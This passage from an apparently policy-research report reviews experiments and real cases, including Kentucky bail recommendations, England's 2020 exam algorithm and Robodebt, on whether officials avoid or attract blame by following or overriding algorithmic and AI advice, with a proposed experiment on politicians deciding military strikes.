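People view doctors who reject AI advice less favorably than the judge who did so. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 1,350 American adults considered a cancer patient whose doctor consults an AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The system recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

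The doctor who accepted a standard recommendation scored highest, averaging 5.77. The doctor who accepted a nonstandard recommendation averaged 5.09, the one who rejected a nonstandard recommendation 4.55, and the one who rejected a standard recommendation 3.87. The last doctor had done two suspicious things, rejecting the AI's advice and giving an unusual dose.

On average, the mock jurors rated a doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI had agreed with the dose, whether or not the dose was standard. Giving the standard dose added another 0.68 points. Rejecting standard advice therefore lowered a doctor's rating by both amounts, or 1.90 points. Rejecting nonstandard advice lowered it by 0.54, because the doctor lost 1.22 points for disagreeing with the AI but gained 0.68 for giving the standard dose. The jurors judged doctors slightly more harshly for rejecting unusual AI advice than for following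 it, although some legal scholars had expected malpractice law to make doctors afraid of following it.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023. The four doctors' ratings fell in the same order, but the AI's agreement now raised a doctor's rating by only 0.42 points, and choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.29. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as such systems became more common, but this result does not show that growth. Since both effects shrank, the cause may be a difference in the samples or the wording of the question rather than a change in attitudes to AI.

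Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they rated rejecting standard advice 0.72 points below accepting it, close to the American gap of 0.71. An official inquiry into a failed military operation would also rely on experts, and if those experts resemble the German doctors, they may be no more forgiving of an override than the public is.

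Neither experiment included a doctor who had no AI system. The difference in blame between doctors who accepted the AI's advice and those who rejected it could therefore come from less blame for accepting, more blame for rejecting, or both. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that did include a radiologist without AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

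Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. At most about 260 jurors read each version, so the six-point drop could be due to chance, but the rise of almost 20 points is much less likely to be. Contradicting the AI clearly increased the radiologist's blame, while agreeing with it reduced the blame little, if at all.

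Bernstein suspects that jurors think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Consistent with this, when jurors learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, the share siding with the patient fell from half to one-third in the case where the AI had also missed the bleed. According to Bernstein, jurors who knew about the AI's errors were also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it. A leader would find it harder to cite an AI's error rate in their defence. Hospitals can measure the rate by checking thousands of scans, but there are far too few wars to measure how often an AI's advice on starting one is wrong.

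A radiologist can also reduce the penalty by forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had found. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it. The researchers did not test why, according to Penn State. Perhaps the first reading showed participants that the radiologist had used their own judgment, or perhaps two readings looked more careful than one.

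### Organisations that rely on algorithms

The public doesn't seem to excuse a whole organisation for using an algorithm either. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by public bodies. Respondents held the organisation no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. They held it more responsible if it had developed the algorithm in-house than if it had got it from outside, so a government that wants to limit its blame may have some reason to buy its AI adviser from a contractor.

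People who blame a machine may still blame the humans involved just as much. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 participants on harm caused by AI decisions, and found high levels of blame for both developers and users. How much participants blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Simple explanations of the AI's decision did not change how much participants blamed the machine, its developers or its users, except that openly discriminatory explanations increased blame for developers and users. The studies did not test whether a human acting without AI would have received more blame, so they cannot show whether using AI reduced the blame users received.

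### Why the experiments disagree

The table shows the effects on the person or organisation that made the decision or handed it over.

| Experiment | Task | Comparison | Effect on blame for following or delegating | Effect on blame for overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher | Splitting money | Delegating or choosing unfairly oneself | Much lower with a human deputy; lower with a die | Not tested |
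| Feier and colleagues | Puzzles that decide someone else's bonus | Delegating or failing oneself | Lower with a machine; no clear change with a person | Not tested |
| Ozer and colleagues | Sentencing a drunk driver | Algorithm's advice or none | Slightly higher, then no clear change | Slightly higher, then no clear change |
| Leib and colleagues | Keeping or donating money | AI or human advice or none | Lower by about a fifth | Higher by about an eighth |
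| Tobia and colleagues | Choosing a chemotherapy dose | Accepting or rejecting AI advice | Lower than for rejecting, especially if the advice is standard | Higher than for accepting |
| Tacconelli and colleagues | Same | Same | Lower than for rejecting if the advice is standard; otherwise no clear difference | Higher than for accepting if the advice is standard |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Missing a brain bleed | AI result or none | No clear change | Much higher |
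| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Discrimination by a public body | Algorithm or human | No reduction | Not tested |

The studies disagree partly because some test delegation and others test advice. Blame fell most in Bartling and Fischbacher's game, where the decision-maker could delegate the choice to another person, whom recipients could punish instead. When the decision-maker kept the final decision, only Leib and colleagues found clear evidence that advice reduced blame, and their decision-makers were selfish rather than mistaken.

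People punished the radiologist for contradicting a machine but hardly punished the judge, even though the machine turned out to be right in both cases. This difference is harder to explain, but it may come from the nature of the two jobs. A bleed is either there or not, and a radiologist who misses one after the AI has found it has failed at the main part of the job. Sentencing also involves questions of mercy and fairness, which many people think a judge should decide personally. In this report's terms, the judge rejected a recommendation, whereas the AI output that the radiologist rejected was close to a prediction.

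The questions differed too. Respondents in the chemotherapy experiments judged whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. They might take a matching recommendation from the machine as evidence of what other competent doctors would do, and so rate the decision as reasonable. Ozer and colleagues asked respondents how much they blamed the judge. These explanations are plausible, but none of the experiments compared a judge with a doctor while keeping everything else the same.

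Public attitudes may also have changed since these studies. Feier and colleagues ran their sessions in 2019, Tobia and colleagues surveyed people in 2020, and Ozer and colleagues finished in 2022, before most people had used a capable AI system. Someone who now asks AI for medical or legal advice might find it stranger for an official to ignore AI advice, or might know better how often that advice is wrong.

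### What stories about judges can show about leaders

In an experiment like the one about the judge, respondents read almost the same story and only the advice changes, so any difference in blame probably comes from the advice. Real cases rarely allow this comparison. The respondents are also suitable because a leader who fears losing an election cares how ordinary voters will judge the decision.

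But the judge in the story has no name, party or opponents. After a failed military operation, people would already like or dislike the leader, and they would hear politicians argue for weeks about whose fault it was. Party loyalty could outweigh a small effect of advice, or the effect could grow if the opposition kept repeating that the computer had warned against the operation. The stories also state what the algorithm advised, while in a real crisis the advice might be secret and the leader might be able to choose which parts to publish. Experiments with military scenarios avoid some of these problems, though most also rely on short invented stories.

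The civilian results are probably most useful for judging which military decisions carry a risk of blame. If an AI adviser predicts an attack, the leader does nothing and the attack comes, the leader is in much the same position as the radiologist who missed the bleed, and could expect a heavy penalty for ignoring the AI. A leader who rejects the AI's recommendation to start a war is more like the judge. Many people would think the decision was the leader's to make, and some would see leaders who obeyed the AI as giving up their responsibility.

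Even a leader who faced the radiologist's penalty for overriding the AI would not follow every recommendation. Suppose the leader cared only about blame and expected it in the same proportions as the mock jurors' verdicts, 2 for failing after following the AI and 3 for failing after overriding it. By the formula in the simple model, the leader would follow any recommendation with more than a 40% chance of being right, compared with 50% if the blame were equal.

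## Do decision-makers follow algorithms for protection or because they trust them?

Suppose a defence minister approves a strike that an AI system recommended, although the ministry's analysts had doubts. The minister may have trusted the system more than the analysts. Or the minister may have thought the system was probably wrong, but expected less blame for a failure after following its advice. Perhaps the minister wanted the strike all along. Someone who knows only what the AI recommended and what the minister did cannot tell which explanation is right.

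In the threshold model, trust raises the leader's estimate that the recommendation is right, while the wish for protection lowers the estimate the leader needs before following it. Either can lead to the same decision. Asking leaders why they followed the recommendation would not help much, because "I trusted the system" is a more respectable answer than "I was protecting myself". The motive matters because the remedies differ. Evidence of the system's errors might correct misplaced trust, but it would do little to sway a leader who already thinks the recommendation is wrong and plans to follow it anyway.

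Researchers can try to separate the motives in two ways. They can add a recommendation to a prediction that the decision-maker already has. The evidence about the case stays the same, so better information cannot explain any change in decisions. Or they can keep the advice the same and vary whether the decision-maker has to answer for a failure. People who follow advice only because they trust it should follow it equally often whether or not they have to answer for a failure.

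### How Kentucky added recommendations to predictions

Kentucky gave its bail judges predictions about defendants before it began giving them recommendations. The economist Alex Albright used this timing to study the effect of recommendations alone, in work last revised in April 2025.

Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged crime. The officer could also report a risk level from a checklist that predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested. The checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The judge then took a few minutes to decide on bail. Albright calls a decision "lenient" if the defendant did not have to put up money to leave jail.

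In June 2011 a new state law recommended leniency for every defendant at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". The legislature was asking for a big change, since about 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk but judges had been lenient in only 32% of cases.

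If recommendations work only by giving judges information about risk, the law should have changed nothing, because judges who already knew a defendant's risk level learned nothing more from a recommendation based entirely on it. If recommendations also reduce the blame for mistakes, leniency should have risen for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for the rest. A bail judge's most visible mistake is to release someone who then commits a crime, and after June 2011 a judge who did this could point out that the state had recommended release.

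Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, partly by comparing how decisions changed over time in the two groups. If judges had become more lenient for some general reason, such as overcrowded jails, leniency should have risen for high-risk defendants too. Instead, it rose by 15 percentage points more for the defendants covered by the recommendation, an increase of about half from a starting rate of 31%.

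The other method looked at defendants near the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but after the law took effect only the first had a recommendation for leniency. Judges were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cut-off than just above it. Part of that gap had other causes. The officer described defendants with 13 points as moderate risk and those with 14 as high risk, and defendants just above the cut-off were also more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points. Judges were lenient to 16% of defendants just above the cut-off, so this is an increase of about 40%.

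One complication is that some judges may have begun to hear the prediction and the recommendation at the same time, because officers did not have to mention the risk level before the new law. Albright estimated how common this was using the other cut-off, between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not.

| Gap in lenient decisions | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
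|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk, where the level changes and, after the law, the recommendation does too | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate risk, where only the level changes | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

If judges had always used the risk levels, the gap in the bottom row should have been the same before and after the law. The earlier gap was about 80% of the later one, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about that share of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, which means that recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for these marginal cases. The estimate for the period before the law is imprecise because it rests on less than three months of data.

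Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge would have known from the officer's description that they were low risk, so the label could have added almost no information. Leniency towards them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### What the judges' motives might have been

These results are hard to explain if recommendations only tell judges how risky a defendant is, and they fit the theory that recommendations reduce liability. But Albright observed only the judges' decisions and did not measure their reasons or how much blame they expected. The liability theory is also one of several that predict more leniency.

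Some judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have learned from the recommendation how much risk the state was willing to accept, rather than anything new about the defendant. Agreeing was also slightly easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. And a judge could have trusted whoever chose the cut-off to have chosen it well. The study therefore shows that new information about defendants' risk was not the main cause, but it does not rule out trust. One way to test for fear of blame would be to compare judges about to face the voters with judges about to retire, since the recommendation should matter more to judges facing an election.

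Albright gives anecdotes to support the liability theory. During New York's recent bail reforms, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. These anecdotes show that officials excuse decisions by saying they had no choice, and that critics blame officials for departing from a risk assessment, but they do not show how often the prospect of either influences a decision.

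Other studies also find that recommendations change decisions, but the reason is similarly unclear. Albright cites work by David Hausman on US immigration detention, where the rate of release fell by half after the authorities stopped recommending release. The predictions changed at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop. Albright also cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that the sentences recommended by official guidelines affected judges' decisions even when the recommendations had been miscalculated. Those judges may have wanted protection from blame, or they may have believed the recommendations were correct.

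If the Kentucky judges did want protection from blame, the recommendation would have made them bolder, because it favoured release, the choice that exposes a judge to blame. An AI recommendation to strike might have the same effect on a leader who would otherwise have held back for fear of being blamed for a failed attack.

The Kentucky judges could also say that the legislature, a separate branch of government, had chosen the cut-off, and no judge could be accused of arranging it. A prime minister whose own defence ministry had bought the AI system and set its instructions would have a weaker excuse. President Bush was in a similar position with his Social Security commission, whose members had to accept his principles in advance.

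### Managers who could avoid explaining a mistake

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch directly varied business managers' personal liability in an experiment. They asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to forecast next year's sales of walking frames. Each manager saw five years of sales figures, then a recommended forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI system, which they could adjust as much as they liked. The researchers deliberately made the recommendation a bad one by using a forecasting method unsuited to sales with a rising trend.

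Managers whose forecast missed by more than 10% had to write a justification of at least 200 characters, and learned that the company's board would question their competence. Some managers would not have to justify their forecast, however wrong it proved, if they left the recommended forecast unchanged. All managers received the same recommendation, so a manager who wanted only to be accurate had no reason to treat it differently because of this exemption.

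When the adviser was a human expert, managers changed the forecast by an average of 5.05% without the exemption and 2.76% with it, as the theory of blame avoidance predicts. Their final forecasts also seemed to become less accurate with the exemption, although that difference could be due to chance. When the adviser was an AI system, managers changed the forecast by an average of 5.18% without the exemption and 5.99% with it. So they apparently gave up accuracy for protection with the human expert but, on average, not with the AI system.

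Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expected their superiors to hold a human adviser responsible more readily than a machine. This explanation is plausible for real companies but doesn't fit this experiment well, because the rules promised managers the same exemption with either adviser. Managers reported feeling less responsible when they had the exemption, whichever adviser they had, but it made them no more inclined to accept the AI's forecast.

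Managers' adjustments to the AI's forecast also varied with how comfortable they were dealing with it. Among managers with the exemption, those who were comfortable adjusted the forecast by an average of 4.48%, compared with 6.85% for those who were not. The researchers treat this comfort as a sign that the managers saw the AI as socially competent, and they conclude that a more humanlike system would make a better scapegoat. If so, officials might be more tempted to defer to a system that discusses its advice in fluent conversation than to one that only displays a number. But only 33 managers had both the AI and the exemption, and the statistical evidence is weak both for the link with comfort and for the overall difference between the human and the AI.

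The threat was also very mild, so a manager who accepted a bad forecast to avoid writing 200 characters might have been lazy rather than afraid. The researchers reply that laziness should have had the same effect with both advisers, but this argument works only if the difference between the advisers is real. The experiment supports the general claim that some people will follow bad advice to avoid answering for a mistake, but it gives no clear support to the claim that they will do so when the adviser is an AI.

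Having to answer for a decision does not always make people follow advice more. In Almog's experiment with blurred images, people switched to the AI's answer less often when they knew that a stranger would review how often they had done so. Following the AI exposed them to scrutiny, whereas the managers could escape scrutiny by following the recommendation. The effect of accountability on deference therefore depends on which choice people expect to have to defend.

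### Unpleasant decisions and self-blame

If people use algorithms to escape blame, we might expect them to do so most for decisions that make others angry. In *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022), 288 people in Germany, mostly students and young professionals, imagined being a senior manager at a large company. They had to predict how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants. For some participants, the predictions would decide who got a promotion, and for the others, who lost their job. Participants could make the predictions themselves or hand the task to an algorithm that was about as accurate as they were.

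Only 23% of people chose the algorithm. The proportion was 25% for dismissals and about 21% for promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the algorithm at work mattered much more. About 30% of people who had not seen it make predictions delegated the task to it, compared with only about 15% of those who had watched it make ten, including its mistakes. People with more confidence in the algorithm were also more likely to use it, and each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of delegating by about 2.5.

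Maasland and Weißmüller's experiment is weaker evidence for trust over protection than it looks, because participants had little to be protected from. The employees were imaginary, so no dismissed worker or angry colleague would ask who had made the decision. Dismissing someone may be unpleasant without carrying any blame. Participants also rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have reported confidence in the algorithm because they had just used it. The safest conclusion is that an unpleasant task alone does not lead many people to use an algorithm, particularly after they have seen it make mistakes.

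In their puzzle experiment, Feier and colleagues found that observers punished people who had delegated to a machine less harshly for a failure. They infer that machines could give decision-makers a stronger incentive to delegate sensitive decisions. This holds only if decision-makers expect the lighter punishment, because people cannot seek protection they do not know about. Observers' punishment of a failure is therefore weak evidence of why the person delegated.

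Some people may follow algorithms to ease their own conscience rather than to avoid criticism. Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, asked people to imagine going to a shop to buy a particular phone. In the scenario, either a shop assistant or an algorithm-based website persuades them to buy a different one, which turns out to be worse for their needs. People who followed the website rated their own responsibility for the choice at 6.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.4 for those who followed the assistant. When they imagined looking back a year later, the averages were 6.4 and 8.1.

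Beretta and colleagues recruited 85 people but excluded more than half, mostly for inconsistent answers or taking too long, which left a small sample of 38. Only the difference a year later was statistically significant, and the two groups did not differ clearly in regret, disappointment or guilt. Everyone in the story followed the advice, so the study cannot show that anyone would follow a machine to feel less responsible. Low self-blame may itself result from trust, because people who think a system is usually right can reasonably feel they did nothing wrong by following it.

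A leader might find it easier to live with a disastrous decision if a machine had recommended it, whatever voters thought. This motive would apply even where the leader had no fear of blame, such as in a secret operation that nobody will ever investigate. It could also make deference harder to prevent, because the leader would still remember the AI's advice even if an inquiry excluded it.

### Trust when nobody assigns blame

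Experiments in security settings have focused on trust. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that it was still being tested. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

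Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that, after advice from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. The researchers think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they gain more.

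Self-confidence mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. People with above-average trust in AI also switched more often if the algorithm had been well tested, while testing mattered less to people who distrusted AI in general. These results are what one would expect if people follow advice because they think it is likely to be right.

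*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The main comparison used the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these trials, and the public in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

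The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain why cadets were harder to mislead. But training is only one of several possible causes. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a capable chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets also came from one country and the public from nine.

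Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that excessive distrust was more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice. Those trials therefore seem to include rounds where the AI confirmed a cadet's correct first answer, and keeping that answer would not be a rejection of the advice.

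Neither aircraft experiment varied blame. Participants did not have to explain a mistake, and no one would accuse them of ignoring the computer. The results therefore cannot show whether fear of blame would have made them follow the AI more. They do show that some people follow wrong advice from a machine when all they stand to gain is a better chance of being right. An officer in a real operations room could therefore accept a mistaken AI identification even without fearing blame.

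The task also differs from a leader's decision because whether an aircraft is hostile is a question of fact, and participants could check the answer against a guide. A president deciding whether to start a war usually has no such guide, and the recommendation depends on values as well as facts. Cadets who reject a wrong aircraft identification might behave differently as generals in a crisis, when a wrong override could end their careers.

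### Why judges override so often

Bail judges often contradict an algorithm's recommendations, which suggests that fear of blame does not make them very reluctant to do so. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain each defendant. The recommendations did influence judges, who released far fewer people once the score was high enough for the algorithm to recommend detention. But judges frequently overrode it for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. Some of them must therefore have released people whom the algorithm recommended detaining, which is the decision Surden expected judges to avoid.

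Judges in Kentucky also kept much of their independence. Albright estimates that out of every 100 defendants for whom the law recommended leniency, judges would have been lenient to 31 anyway, were lenient to about 15 more because the law changed, and overrode the recommendation for the other 54 or so.

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have made better decisions if they had deferred to the algorithm more. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Judges' overrides raised the rate at which released defendants missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine out of ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good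 use of information it did not have, such as a defendant's mental health or finances.

Judges who often override recommendations may still fear blame, since jailing someone the algorithm recommended releasing is less likely to cause a scandal than letting them go. Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, less accurate judges became much more likely to detain other defendants who were clearly low risk. The researchers treat this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright points out that it could also reflect fear, if such cases make the public watch lenient judges more closely.

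Fear of blame can produce overrides as well as deference. For example, a leader may reject a recommendation to strike because a failed attack would bring more blame than a missed opportunity. An observer who saw only the override might mistake it for independent judgment. The record of overrides counts against a strong version of the theory, in which hardly any official dares to contradict a machine, but it is consistent with a weaker version, in which the wish to avoid blame determines the decision in a minority of close cases.

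Bail decisions may also be a poor guide to how often leaders would override AI recommendations. A judge makes many bail decisions and can expect most mistakes to go unnoticed, while a head of government makes few decisions about war, and each gets far more attention. The leader therefore risks more blame, but also has more time and more advisers to help examine a doubtful recommendation.

### An experiment with political leaders

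None of these studies tested politicians, and none measured both trust and expected blame in the same people. An experiment could measure both in legislators and former ministers, ideally those with experience of defence or foreign affairs. This would be difficult but possible, since Lucas and colleagues interviewed nearly 1,000 politicians about voters.

Each politician would read the intelligence on a fictional crisis and privately estimate the chance that a strike was the right choice. An AI adviser would then recommend striking or holding back. The politician would give a second estimate and make a decision. The change between the two estimates would measure how far the politician trusted the advice. Before deciding, each politician would learn which of three conditions applied:

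- no inquiry: nobody will ever find out what the politician decided;
- an inquiry that knows the advice: if the decision fails, journalists and members of a rival party will question the politician, and they will know what the AI recommended;
- an inquiry that does not know the advice: the same people will ask about the failure, but the AI's recommendation will stay secret and the politician may not mention it.

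The most important comparison is between the inquiry that will know about the recommendation and the one that won't. Expecting any inquiry might change how politicians decide, for example by making them take more care, but only an inquiry that knows about the recommendation can excuse them for following it or attack them for overriding it. If politicians who think the recommendation equally likely to be right follow it more often when the inquiry will know about it, a wish for protection could explain the difference, while trust could not easily do so. If they follow it less often, they are probably afraid of seeming to abdicate responsibility. If there is no difference, protection from blame matters little to them, at least in an exercise.

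The crises would have to be difficult, since fear of blame mostly changes close decisions. In an easy case everyone would make the same choice in all three conditions, and researchers could wrongly conclude that blame does not matter. The sample would also have to be fairly large. If 40% of politicians followed a doubtful recommendation under one inquiry and 55% under the other, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

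Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Researchers could give some politicians only the AI's prediction, for instance that the adversary will probably attack within two days, and give others the same prediction with a recommendation to strike first. If the recommendation led to more strikes even with no inquiry, something other than outside blame would have to explain the increase, and the same might be true of the judges in Kentucky. Researchers could also ask politicians how much blame they expected in each case, then show half of them the evidence from Ozer and colleagues that an algorithm's advice hardly changed how much people blamed a judge. If those politicians then followed doubtful recommendations less often, they had probably been following them partly because of a mistaken belief about how the public assigns blame.

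Politicians in an exercise don't risk losing office or a place in the history books, so a small effect might still mean a large one in a real crisis. Politicians might also persuade themselves that the advice is sound because following it is convenient, in which case their second estimate would make self-protection look like trust. The experiment could detect some of this self-persuasion. Politicians in all three conditions would read the same evidence and advice, so their estimates should be about the same on average. If those who expected an inquiry with access to the advice reported more confidence in the AI than the others, the prospect of blame would have produced some of that confidence.

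## Have politicians escaped blame by pointing to an algorithm?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence about real politicians comes from public failures in which an algorithm played a part. Three of these led to official inquiries: England's exam grades in 2020, Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. No politician clearly escaped blame because of the algorithm in any of the three. Ministers more often pointed to the officials who had designed or run the system.

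### England's "mutant algorithm"

When the Covid-19 pandemic closed England's schools in March 2020, the government cancelled the exams that decide university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised holding them with pupils spaced apart or, failing that, delaying them. Calculating grades without exams was its third choice. In evidence for the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had chosen calculated grades without consulting the regulator further. Williamson also directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years, and Ofqual designed an algorithm to do it.

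Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The algorithm then changed about four in ten of the A-level estimates, nearly always downwards, to fit each school's past results. Taylor explained why pupils found this unfair. If 1,000 pupils each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 will miss it in a normal year because the exam goes badly on the day. Ofqual in effect used statistics and the teachers' rankings to pick those 200 in advance, although all 1,000 could reasonably consider themselves A-grade pupils.

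The algorithm lowered more than a quarter of a million A-level results, according to Times Higher Education's *Top DfE civil servant step down after English exams fiasco*. After four days of protest, the government went back to the teachers' estimates. On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a Leicestershire school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. He had earlier called the calculated grades "robust" and "dependable", as ITV News' *Boris Johnson sacks education mandarin and blames exam fiasco on ‘mutant algorithm’* (2020) pointed out.

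The algorithm had done roughly what the government asked for, although the word "mutant" suggests that it had changed into something nobody wanted. In October 2025, Johnson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the algorithm "plainly was a disaster". The inquiry's lawyer replied that the algorithm's whole purpose was to mark grades down if teachers had been too generous. Johnson accepted this, and said the system had failed despite good intentions.

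Ministers had also received warnings. Halfon (2020), in *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series*, set out the Education Committee's findings in a letter to Williamson. Jon Coles, a former senior official in the education department, had told ministers in July that hundreds of thousands of results could be wrong. The final model predicted only about 60% of grades correctly, although the committee could not establish whether Ofqual had told ministers to expect this. Coles later testified that Williamson had told him he might be right, but it was too late to do anything. According to Tes' *Williamson admits ‘many mistakes’ made in DfE Covid response* (2025), Williamson said he did not recall this.

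A Cabinet Office note dated 24 August, two days before the "mutant algorithm" remark, concluded that many of the faults "were known about and could have been corrected" before results day. It said one likely reason nobody had corrected them was that the centre of government had failed to hold the department and Ofqual to account. Johnson may not have read the note before he made the remark. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that, as far as he remembered, the criticisms had surfaced only after the results came out, and that he had not been expert enough to judge whether Ofqual's system would work.

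Williamson blamed Ofqual, which he said had assured him that the formula was fair. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the department's most senior civil servant, would leave because Johnson wanted "fresh official leadership". Critics called both scapegoats, and the departures fit the scapegoating strategy that Weaver described. In a private message Johnson had written that the department needed a new top official and better ministers, but Williamson kept his job for another year.

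Johnson blamed the algorithm in public, while officials bore most of the immediate consequences. It is hard to tell whether having an algorithm to blame helped Williamson keep his job. He had helped run Johnson's campaign for the party leadership, so Johnson may have had other reasons to keep him.

Events in Scotland suggest that the excuse made little difference. The Scottish exams authority had also lowered many grades to match schools' past results, and the row broke out there a week earlier. The first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, apologised and said her government had got it wrong. Her education secretary, John Swinney, restored the teachers' grades and survived a vote of no confidence with the support of the Scottish Greens. Ministers in the two countries explained similar failures very differently, but both education secretaries stayed in office because they still had enough political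 support.

Ofqual's experience is closer to that of a leader who defers to an adviser. Its board privately doubted that the system could be fair to individual pupils, and it could lawfully have refused the minister's direction. Instead, Halfon wrote, it "simply followed the ministerial direction and hoped for the best". Ofqual argued that a regulator should not normally overrule an elected minister. This did not persuade the committee, partly because the board's published minutes showed how serious its doubts had been. A leader who followed an AI recommendation despite recorded doubts could have the same difficulty defending the decision.

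### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments. Claimants' payments depended on the income they reported each fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the person's reports. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. The calculation would show earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight, and the government would demand money back unless the person could prove the figure wrong.

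Officials in the Department of Human Services devised the robodebt scheme, and Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, took it to Cabinet in 2015. The government abandoned it in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful. According to InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023), the government expected to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million running the scheme. It also reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims.

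A Royal Commission found in July 2023 that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he presented the proposal without the caveat that it "required legislative and policy change", the Goulburn Post reported. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten read out the commission's findings against two later ministers. It found that Christian Porter should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it had on the scheme, and that Stuart Robert had publicly defended the scheme with statistics he knew could not be right.

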